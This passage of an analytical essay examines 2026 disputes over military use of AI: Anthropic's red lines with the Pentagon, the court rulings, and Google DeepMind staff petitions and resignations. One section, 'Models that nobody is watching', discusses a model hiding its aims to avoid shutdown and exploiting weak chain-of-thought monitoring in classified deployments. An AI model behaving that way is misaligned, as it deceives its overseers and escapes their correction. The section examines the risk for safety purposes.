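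The same fear applies to the companies. If a handful of executives decided what an army's AI would and would not do, they too would hold a great deal of power. Hegseth makes a cruder form of this argument when he complains about unelected tech executives, and people on the left make it as well. Scott (2026) warns in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that government-backed management of the most advanced AI could make the few companies building it indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Training a model to refuse is also a safeguard only if the people who train it choose well what it should refuse.

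### Models that nobody is watching

Developers cannot yet be sure that a model has the aims they tried to give it. A model with different aims might hide them to avoid being shut down. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, which trained staff can read for signs of deception. Turner says this record is extremely informative, though not perfectly accurate. He expects any credible argument that DeepMind's future models are safe to rely heavily on it.

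In a classified deployment, the developer's staff cannot read the model's reasoning, and Turner thinks that by default nobody at the Pentagon will be trained to do so. He adds that such a deployment would be an attractive target for a deceptive model, because supervision is weak and the model would have access to powerful people and important systems. He hopes the armed forces will learn to do the monitoring themselves, with help from the US government's centre for testing AI, and is not asking for Google's engineers to read military secrets.

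The Pentagon could accept this argument more easily than the employees' others, because it takes no decision away from commanders, and no commander wants a tool that deceives its users. But Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" in his memo, which does not suggest that he would wait for trained monitors.

Turner's premises are harder to check than the ones about surveillance. He is guessing how Google installed Gemini, and the Pentagon may have specialists whom outsiders do not know about. Isolating a model from the internet also has advantages, because a misbehaving model then has fewer ways to reach other systems. Turner's argument justifies supervising classified work better, not refusing to do it, so it gives little support to employees who oppose all military contracts.

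### Present wars and future systems

Biddle contrasts Liguori with the AI researchers who had resigned over fears that AI might turn against humanity. She left because of what Google was already doing for the American and Israeli armed forces. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April also emphasised the present, saying in a letter quoted by Common Dreams that human lives "are already being lost" and that misuse of the technology was putting civil liberties at risk "at home and abroad".

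The two groups disagree most about the government. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI may see the state as the only body strong enough to slow the companies down. In July more than 1,300 people, many of them at leading AI developers, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow them. Someone who is mainly angry about air strikes and deportations sees the same government as the danger. The union wing of the movement belongs to this second group, and monitoring would not satisfy its demand. The Communication Workers Union, which represents DeepMind staff in Britain, wants Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries altogether, according to Fortune.

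The two concerns overlap more than Biddle's contrast suggests. In the resignation letter, Liguori also called the race to deploy AI agents, in the present state of society, "a terrible idea". Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind the same month, raised both kinds of objection and saw the Pentagon contract as evidence of how Google would handle more advanced AI. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work, or "to develop artificial superintelligence safely in the future", according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

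Both groups object to the loss of oversight. Kirsch complained that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. Liguori objected to Ette Media that companies were "giving away any monitoring power" along with the technology. Although Kirsch was thinking partly of superintelligence and Liguori of Gaza, a contract that let Google see and stop harmful uses would have addressed part of each complaint.

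### Protection for Americans only

Turner's February petition to Jeff Dean copied Anthropic's limits, and so left foreigners without protection from surveillance. That wording had a principled defense, since the US Constitution gives people in the United States rights that foreigners abroad mostly lack, and spying on other countries is an accepted part of intelligence work. Amodei openly supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

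The request was still odd coming from DeepMind's staff, since the laboratory has its headquarters in London. Liguori, for example, is an Italian living there. Staff like her who signed were in effect asking for protection from their own product that would cover Americans but not them. People who objected to Google's work for Israel had even less reason to be satisfied, because the people they worried about were not Americans either.

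The wording does not fully protect Americans, either. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that programmes aimed at foreigners also collect large volumes of Americans' communications without a warrant. The government does not call this mass domestic surveillance, because it is not aiming at Americans. The ACLU says one such programme has nearly 300,000 targets overseas and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The ACLU supported Anthropic in court but thought the report raised "important questions" about where the company's red line lay.

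Turner came to regret the narrow wording as a bargaining mistake. A narrower request can be worth making if it is easier to grant, but Google granted no binding limit, so the wording gained the petitioners nothing and left foreigners out of their demands.

### Engineers and elected governments

Defenders of the administration argue mainly from democratic legitimacy. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) sets out the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. The institute argues in its brief that a private company has no business setting "the terms of war" for the country's elected leaders. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no such power over a research scientist at Google.

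Employees and their supporters reply that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose the contractors that suit it. As long as the Pentagon can buy from somebody else, an engineer who declines to help is deciding only how to use their own labour.

That reply works better for Anthropic alone than for the open letter. If the letter's organisers had achieved the joint refusal they wanted, the government might have had no other supplier, and a fairly small group of researchers and executives would have settled a national policy, at least for a while. The government could still have responded lawfully, for instance by asking Congress for a statute and arguing for it in public. But O'Neill is right that a successful boycott by every supplier would be an exercise of power as well as conscience.

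Employees have a stronger answer on surveillance, because elected representatives have not really made the decision that employees are accused of overruling. Congress has never voted to let agencies use AI to profile Americans from data the agencies bought. Demand Progress published a letter in which 133 organisations, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, asked Congress to pass safeguards against AI surveillance as soon as possible. This request suggests that they were not trying to take the decision away from the legislature.

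The executive branch has also interpreted surveillance law in secret. After the September 2001 attacks, government lawyers approved the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public did not see their reasoning until years later. Voters cannot hold officials to account for a legal interpretation they have not seen. The argument from legitimacy is strongest when a legislature has openly debated a use of AI and allowed it.

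### Falling behind China

In his memo, Hegseth treats delay as the main danger, and Hassabis has defended Google's work with governments as necessary for democratic values to prevail. Turner describes this way of thinking as "beat China". The reasoning is that if a rival's armed forces use AI without restrictions, any restriction at home helps the rival.

This objection doesn't fit Amodei well, because he shares the goal. He says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He told CBS that the company accepted 98 to 99 percent of the military's uses. The dispute over the remaining 1 to 2 percent led the Pentagon to remove a model it had relied on, which is hard to explain if speed was its overriding concern.

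The objection is much weaker against the red line on profiling Americans than against the one on autonomous weapons. Profiling Americans does little to deter China, and the government has not explained why it would. But if one side's drones can find and attack targets without waiting for a person, the other side may lose while it waits. Turner grants that the United States must adopt such weapons to survive, but says that Google could still supply the ethical uses and withhold the rest. If the weapons are necessary, however, somebody has to supply them, and he has not said who should. Amodei's position is stronger on this point because he opposes only weapons that do not yet work well enough, and an army gains nothing from those.

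### Tools that their makers cannot police

A language model that summarises messages for a murder inquiry can do the same with a dissident's messages, and the two requests may look identical. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built safeguards into Claude as well as into its contract. However, a model's safeguards can respond only to what the user shows it, and the supplier knows even less when the model runs on a classified network. Turner notes that Amodei still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

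Limits can still be useful. A supplier that runs the model in its own cloud can watch for patterns that no single request would reveal. Even a limit that the supplier cannot check gives an officer something to cite when refusing an order and a witness something definite to report. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company has a consistent process for reviewing public sector contracts, which covers its acceptable use policies and AI principles. That process can catch an obviously bad contract, but not a bad use of a general one after Google has signed it.

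The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April agreed with the Pentagon's defenders that the company could not police Gemini on secret networks, but drew the opposite conclusion. According to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*, they wrote that the only way to be sure of avoiding such harms was to "reject any classified workloads". Liguori told Bloomberg that Google had responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust its leaders.

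### Selling to the military and objecting to it

Amodei says the Pentagon used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The armed forces also used it in a system that helps pick targets in Iran. A company that has contributed this much to military work may seem to have little standing to object to going further.

Taking one job does not oblige anyone to take every other job. An army surgeon can refuse to assist at an interrogation without being a hypocrite. But the earlier work does weaken the idea that a clear boundary separates Anthropic from the killing. If an officer has a few seconds to approve a target that Claude has ranked first, that arrangement differs from an autonomous weapon only in degree.

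The employees' position is a little different, because few of them had any say in the contracts. Turner worked on AI safety, and Liguori on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. But a company can use admirable projects to make the rest of its business look better. Liguori came to think that her project served as "ethics washing", and that nobody could do any good from inside Google.

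## The employees' brief in Anthropic's lawsuits

On 9 March 2026, Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two federal courts. Hours later, Nolan reported, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. Until then, staff had mostly made their case to managers, who could ignore it, but the brief went to a judge who could overrule the Pentagon.

### What a brief offers employees

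According to Fortune (2025), once a judge accepts an amicus brief, it joins the court record and the judge can consider its arguments. The judge can still ignore the brief, but has to decide the case and publish her reasons, in which she may quote it.

Fortune reported that twelve former OpenAI employees wanted to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One said he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. That made him more believable, but the judge refused to let the group file. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin (2026) granted the first requests to file in a short order on 12 March and let anyone else submit a brief without asking permission. She gave Anthropic's supporters until the next day and the government's until 17 March, and told both parties to answer the outside briefs in their own briefs.

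The employees who signed had an advantage similar to that of the man with the OpenAI shares. They knew the technology, and their employers stood to gain business if the Pentagon shut Anthropic out. They were not neutral, though, because the government could treat their own companies the same way. Their brief was also not strictly evidence, since they did not testify under oath and the government's lawyers could not question them.

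### Who signed, and in what capacity

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government in the United States, organised the brief and filed it for the employees through its AI for Democracy Action Lab. Recruitment was hurried. Turner signed and brought in some colleagues. With an organiser's encouragement, he also asked Jeff Dean, whom he was already lobbying about Google's own contract, and Dean signed.

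Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories. Turner says that 18 came from Google DeepMind and that he recruited eight of them, which leaves about 19 from OpenAI. Lin's August ruling, citing a later filing, gives the total as 38. By either count, about one person signed the brief for every 24 who had signed "We Will Not Be Divided". Turner attributes the lower number to haste, but signing the brief was also a bigger commitment, because it put people's names before a court in a case against the government.

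The employees all signed in a personal capacity, as Irpan (2026) points out in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. Their jobs gave the court a reason to hear them, but their brief did not commit Google or OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) filed a brief in its own name on 10 March, supporting a temporary order against the designation, while Google filed nothing.

Dean signed in a personal capacity and did not speak for Google, but officials could reasonably wonder what his signature indicated about the company. He was its chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, which Google was offering the Pentagon. By Turner's account, he was also the only Google executive to take a public stand.

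Irpan considered whether signing might harm his career and decided that it probably wouldn't do much harm. He accepted that the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and cancel the contract, but he objected to the designation, which he called "an exceptionally retributive action which helps nobody".

### The signers' arguments

The signers argued that even the best current AI "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", and that the government should not have it for mass surveillance of Americans. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes both points, along with the signers' view that other scientists widely shared Anthropic's concerns.

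This helped Anthropic because Hegseth had presented its red lines as a sign of disloyalty. If experts at competing companies would have drawn the same lines, they are weak evidence of disloyalty. The argument was stronger on weapons than on surveillance. AI researchers can tell a court how often a model misidentifies things, but they have no special authority on whether the government should profile its citizens, which is a political question.

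The signers insisted that these limits must exist, without claiming that a supplier's contract was the best place for them. They wrote that there were "various ways to establish these guardrails." People who preferred an act of Congress could therefore sign, and so could people who wanted more than the brief asked for. Irpan opposes all fully autonomous weapons, except possibly for shooting down a missile already in flight.

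The signers also predicted that punishing a leading American developer with the designation would harm the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness and "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. For example, if a Google researcher published evidence that Gemini was unfit for some military task, officials would have a reason to distrust Google, and Google's managers would then have a reason to discourage similar papers.

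The first prediction is hard to test. When the government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, Lin replied that her order had been protecting the company since March. The second prediction helped Anthropic more in court, because whether speech was chilled is part of the legal test for retaliation.

### Why two courts were involved

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had designated it under two separate laws, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic could challenge the first designation, made under the power Congress created in 2010, in an ordinary trial court, together with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has its own route for appeals. Anthropic therefore petitioned the federal appeals court in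 Washington, the D.C. Circuit, directly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Neither court could lift the designation being challenged in the other.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under the 2010 power, Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors | Designation under the 2018 act |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the measures | 8 April: three judges left the designation in force |
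| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |
| Position afterwards | Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The employees filed in both courts. They submitted their brief to the appeals court on 13 March and filed again on 22 April, as the judges prepared to hear the full case. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 briefs for Anthropic that day, including ones from Catholic theologians, former heads of the armed services and 149 former judges. It lists one for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

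### Opposite rulings in the spring

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing position while a case continues. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". A judge considering such an order must weigh its effect on the public as well as the parties, and outside briefs are most useful on that question. Lin wrote that many of the briefs in this case warned of harm to the public, in part because experts would no longer feel free to debate AI safety. She did not single out any brief, so her remark does not show how much the employees' brief contributed.

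The injunction restored the situation as it stood on the morning of 27 February, so the Pentagon could still switch suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency halt to the order. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of that court refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during the war with Iran. They did not want to make the military keep dealing with a supplier it had rejected. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

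The two courts also explained the designation differently. According to the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Anthropic's refusal had prompted it. Lin thought the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. The employees had argued that the damage would spread through their whole field, but the appeals judges treated the harm on Anthropic's side as financial harm to one company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

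The hearing on 19 May showed that the employees' technical argument could be used against Anthropic. The signers had told the court that today's models were too unreliable to choose whom to kill, but two of the three judges treated unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

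### Lin's August ruling

Lin decided most of her case on 27 August without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

- The company had engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects.
- The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking.
- The speech was a substantial motive for that response.

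Lin cited the employees on the second point in her ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quoting their warning that the measures chilled "professional debate" about the benefits and risks of advanced AI. She also mentioned the employees in her account of the facts, alongside the trade associations whose members feared the same treatment.

The employees' argument became part of a judgment against the Pentagon, which a petition could not have achieved. But the government had not disputed that its measures would deter speech, so Anthropic would probably have won that point without the employees. Lin relied on sworn statements from Anthropic's own chief science officer and head of public sector to assess whether the company could tamper with a model already in use. She did not need to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and she did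 not cite the signers on that question.

Other parts of her reasoning supported the signers more directly. She found that the government had set out to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example is meant to deter others, and she presumed that those others were AI companies and defence contractors. The signers worked for two of those companies.

The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, since the records did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude, but Lin noted that if officials really feared that, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation even by accepting their terms. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president,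 and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before officials labeled it a security risk, partly because it could easily have corrected their mistaken belief that it had a back door into the Pentagon's systems. She found that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott the company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action. Lin refused the government's request to delay her permanent injunction by a week.

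### The September reversal in Washington

Four weeks later, the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 act. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Henderson dissented, disputing that Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement with Lin. Both courts considered whether the government had violated the Constitution, and they reached opposite conclusions about two designations Hegseth made on the same day for much the same reasons. Lin looked closely at what officials had said and done, and concluded that their security concerns were a pretext. Katsas deferred far more to the secretary's judgment of the risk. A ruling in Washington does not bind Lin's court, which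 is in the Ninth Circuit, so the conflict could last until a higher court settles it.

Lin had struck down the measures that most affected Anthropic's ordinary business, but the remaining designation still excluded the company from military contracts. Part of what the employees feared also remains possible, since officials can still use the 2018 act against the next supplier they distrust.

### Pentagon doubts about Google

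The brief may also have affected Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. On 18 March, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company. Two people familiar with the talks traced this to 2018, when Google gave up its drone contract after staff protested. A former official told the newspaper that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to the concern by reminding decision makers of those protests. Some people in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

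Turner believes he contributed to this hesitation, because he had recruited Dean and nearly half of Google's signers. He also says the negotiations ran into difficulty partly because of the brief. The newspaper's account supports the first claim better than the second, because it described worried officials but did not say the signatures had held up a deal.

Even the first claim depends on one unnamed former official, who was describing what other people thought. Nobody outside the talks can separate the effect of the brief from that of the memory of Project Maven, or the effect of Dean's signature from that of the other signatures. OpenAI staff had signed the same brief, but the officials' reported doubts were about Google, which suggests that Google's history mattered more than the brief. The Pentagon still signed with Google about six weeks later.

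These doubts could even have worked against the signers' aims. A customer who expects a supplier to back out has good reason to want a contract that makes it difficult, and Google's April agreement expressly denied the company any right to veto lawful operations. No published evidence connects that clause to the brief, and Hegseth had been demanding unrestricted use since January.

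## Petitions and private lobbying inside Google

A few Google employees were trying to stop the company from signing a deal with the Pentagon, while some Pentagon officials worried that staff might later make it back out of one. The best-documented attempt is by Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who published *Why I left Google DeepMind* on 15 July, five weeks after leaving the company. Turner summarizes private conversations without quoting them, and warns readers that they cannot check his summaries. Journalists independently reported his petition, the later letter to Sundar Pichai and the deal. But Turner is the only source for his posts to colleagues, his memo, his lunch with Jeff Dean and his exchange with Demis Hassabis, and for most of what happened at a conference in Paris.

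### Looking for one indispensable person

In January, Turner wanted Google to drop its immigration enforcement customers, but he ruled out the usual methods of protest. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he assumed its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. He doubted Pichai would care much if 100 research engineers resigned. But he believed AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, and that Pichai might listen to one of them.

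Turner chose Dean, Google's 30th employee, who had publicly criticised ICE. When Turner wrote to him in February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three, but none answered. He then asked Dean to meet, and Dean agreed to lunch a few weeks later. By then, the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic and Turner had a more urgent request.

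On 26 February, Turner posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel for current events, urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". It drew more than 125 heart reactions. He kept posting, partly because he knew some senior managers read the channel and would see arguments he felt too junior to send them directly. He also wanted uneasy colleagues to see that they were not alone. After OpenAI announced its deal, he explained the weaknesses of the deal's safeguards to make it harder for Google's leaders to win staff over with similar ones.

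Organising openly had become difficult at Google. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Turner therefore treated people who had reacted to his posts with hearts as likely supporters and wrote to them privately about a petition.

About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed the petition within a day or two, more than signed the 2024 DeepMind letter. They asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed the red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner had marked the petition as not public, but the New York Times obtained it. The newspaper also reported a footnote in which many signatories said they opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world. They had left this out of their demands to improve their chances.

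Dean, a senior executive, could not cancel a contract himself, but Turner hoped the signatures would make him feel responsible for the issue and confident that DeepMind's staff supported him. Around that time Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. In March he signed the employees' amicus brief for Anthropic. Neither the post nor the brief committed him to opposing Google's own deal.

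### The poll that IASEAI never held

Turner read about Hegseth's ultimatum in Paris, where he was attending a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Turner, who had worked in Russell's laboratory, thought a statement from Russell and other famous researchers would influence the many people at DeepMind who admired them.

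He first approached Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited living computer scientist, whose office declined to make a statement and gave no reason. By Turner's account, Russell agreed over lunch on 25 February to speak out, to approach Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and to put the question to IASEAI's members.

At the closing session that day, Turner asked Russell what he would say to Google and OpenAI. According to Turner's transcript, Russell defended a company's right to refuse a sale "without threat of economic destruction", but said that whether the two companies followed Anthropic's example was "up to them". Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, then asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business freely. Nitzberg said the association would ask its members for their opinions and invited non-members to join, which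 Turner did for $75.

Nitzberg had told him by text that the survey would close on Thursday night. If two thirds of members agreed, Russell would sign a statement for the association, and if not, he would sign one personally. No survey appeared. On the Thursday, Nitzberg said that the association could not act until after Anthropic's deadline. Turner says he later gave several other reasons:

- The association did not know which principle to cite.
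- Joining the news coverage had advantages and disadvantages.
- It was better to settle first how the association should handle such situations.
- Anthropic had by then made a statement of its own.

Turner kept writing to Nitzberg and eventually asked only for private introductions to senior people at Google, which would not have required anyone to criticise the government in public. He did not get the introductions, but Nitzberg refunded his membership fee.

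Turner calls the poll a broken promise, which describes Nitzberg's announcement better than Russell's, since Russell had told the audience only that they would "try to get an online poll if we have time". Two days was very little time for a young organisation to survey its members and agree on a text. But Google did not sign for another two months, and lack of time does not explain why the association stayed silent throughout.

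In September 2025, Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Nitzberg all signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked for an international agreement against uses such as mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The call named no opponent, whereas a statement in February would have put them publicly at odds with the US government in the middle of a fight. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason they held back, though the reasons he attributes to Nitzberg are mostly procedural. It is unclear whether a statement would have changed Google's decision, but it might have helped Turner with his next task, persuading managers that the danger was real.

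### Managers' assurances and the lunch with Dean

All through March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept "any lawful use" terms. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected them to sign anyway. He argued that Google had given way when much less was at stake, for example by handing a student protester's account data to ICE without the notice its terms of service promised. He also argued that Google had large government contracts to protect, that it was exposed to antitrust action by the Justice Department, and that DeepMind's AI principles had become too vague to stop anyone.

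As far as Turner can tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers who read it. Even if their optimism was sincere, it hurt the campaign, because managers who expected Google to refuse a deal had no reason to risk a quarrel with Pichai over it.

Turner prepared to argue at the lunch with Dean that, by signing the Future of Life Institute's pledge in 2018, Dean had in effect already agreed to leave if Google supplied its AI without restrictions. Several other senior employees had signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

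Turner did not want the plan to depend on them, though. He imagined Pichai offering the more senior members of a group $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the others would lose confidence in one another and give up. The open letter's organisers had seen the same problem between companies. Relying on Dean alone avoided it, but the plan would fail completely if he chose not to act.

Turner and Dean met in Mountain View on 17 March. Turner brought the 25-page framework he had written for government contracts and proposed that Dean lead its review body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner discloses nothing else about the conversation, so his essay does not show what Dean thought of the Pentagon's terms or whether Dean ever discussed them with Pichai.

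### The message to Hassabis

Turner next spent a week trying to get the framework to Hassabis through the management hierarchy. On 1 April he gave up and messaged Hassabis directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework.

The senior staff did not answer at first. After a reminder, one of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. Turner replied that Google might not have months, because Hegseth had set a deadline of 8 July for putting "any lawful use" terms into contracts. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He also asked the senior staff to decide openly whether Hassabis should look at the framework again, and they did not reply. In a shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says that the junior staff did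 give the framework an initial review.

Turner allows that the talks with the Pentagon were probably well advanced by April, and that the policy staff may have thought it too late to introduce a new system of review. Hassabis also had doubts about review bodies. He had once tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Google refused. He later told his biographer that such a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that he had decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead.

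Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure with worse incentives, including shares in the company and loyalty to colleagues. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the Pentagon contract the test of Hassabis's reliance on trust. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes him recalling that the independent ethics board reportedly agreed when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 had met once, informally, before the companies effectively abandoned it. The example supports both Hassabis's low opinion of boards and Kirsch's low opinion of relying on trust.

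### The letter to Pichai

Turner had heard rumours of a deal by the last weekend of April. He offered to work through the weekend on anything Dean thought useful, and he signed a letter to Pichai.

The organisers sent the letter on Monday 27 April and gave it to Bloomberg, whereas Turner had avoided the press throughout. The Financial Times counted more than 560 signatures, while *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), an AFP report in The Peninsula, put the number at more than 600. The signatories included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, which made it hard to dismiss the letter as the work of junior staff.

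The employees wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", and added that the systems also make mistakes. They said that working so closely with the technology gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but said their concern "extends beyond" these, so they asked Pichai to refuse all classified work rather than just those two uses. They also warned him of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world".

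The letter came too late to affect the negotiations. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), the first press report of the letter, appeared at 12:10 p.m. Washington time. The two sides signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). If that was also Washington time, they signed less than four hours after the first report.

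Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 that night from a Signal group. Kirsch found out when he woke up, and told Business Insider that he was "incredibly ashamed", IBTimes UK reported. A week later many employees still did not know, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Some had never heard of the letter either, though it had about a thousand signatures by then. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Emil Michael called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic.

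Employees who opposed the deal turned to demanding more transparency and better oversight of the military's use of Gemini, which they thought they might still win. "Maven is not over", the letter's organisers said. The dispute also continued inside DeepMind. In August, Fortune (2026) listed it, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent staff, among the troubles that had made insiders wonder whether Google had lost its way.

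### Management's answers

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, answered the critics in a memo on Tuesday 28 April. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote. The DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

Walker gave employees several reasons for working with the military. He said that democracies would benefit if Google stayed engaged with governments, that Google had already done classified work on cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and veterans' health care, and that governments could run open-source AI on their own systems anyway. He agreed that AI was "not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance" or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

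He nominally accepted the red lines in the petition to Dean, but he disagreed with the petitioners about whether Google should be able to enforce them. His examples did not settle that disagreement, because allowing any lawful use permits far more than translation. He also wrote that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs", the kind of reasoning the organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had hoped to prevent.

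Turner contrasts the deal with Hassabis's statement that "nothing's changed about our principles". Hassabis said this to Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview that TIME published exactly a year before Google signed. He was defending the removal of the weapons pledge from Google's AI Principles, not replying to Turner's campaign. Two months before the interview, he had told Axios much the same in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025): "We're the same people who we were yesterday."

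In the interview, Hassabis said the core of the principles was that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He was right that this test had survived from 2018, but Google had removed the list of things it would not do however large the benefits. Turner argues that a rule to decide each case on its merits is not a principle, because a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

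Google could still turn down military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had advanced. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective".

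The employees' campaign cannot have caused this decision, because Google told the government of it on 11 February, two weeks before the petition to Dean. The decision does suggest that Google's reviewers could stop a project that was plainly about weapons. Turner credits the company for it but points out that a contract for general use on secret networks gives the same reviewers nothing comparable to examine.

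### Why the campaign failed

Hardly anyone refused Turner outright. Apart from Bengio's office, the people he approached agreed and then did nothing, passed him to someone else, or stopped replying. None of them had to answer him by a set date, and Google could sign without their answers, so delay favoured the deal. The framework was the most carefully prepared part of the campaign and also the easiest to delay.

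Turner blames much of the failure on executives who did not press hard enough. He thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and he infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat. Dean was clearly valuable to the company. He said that when he decided in August to leave for a start-up, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him.

The inference is shaky, though. Turner himself believes that the Pentagon would have rejected binding limits from Google, so their absence is weak evidence of how hard Dean argued. He may have objected in private and lost. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* also cautions against blaming Dean in particular, because he went further than almost anyone else at Google.

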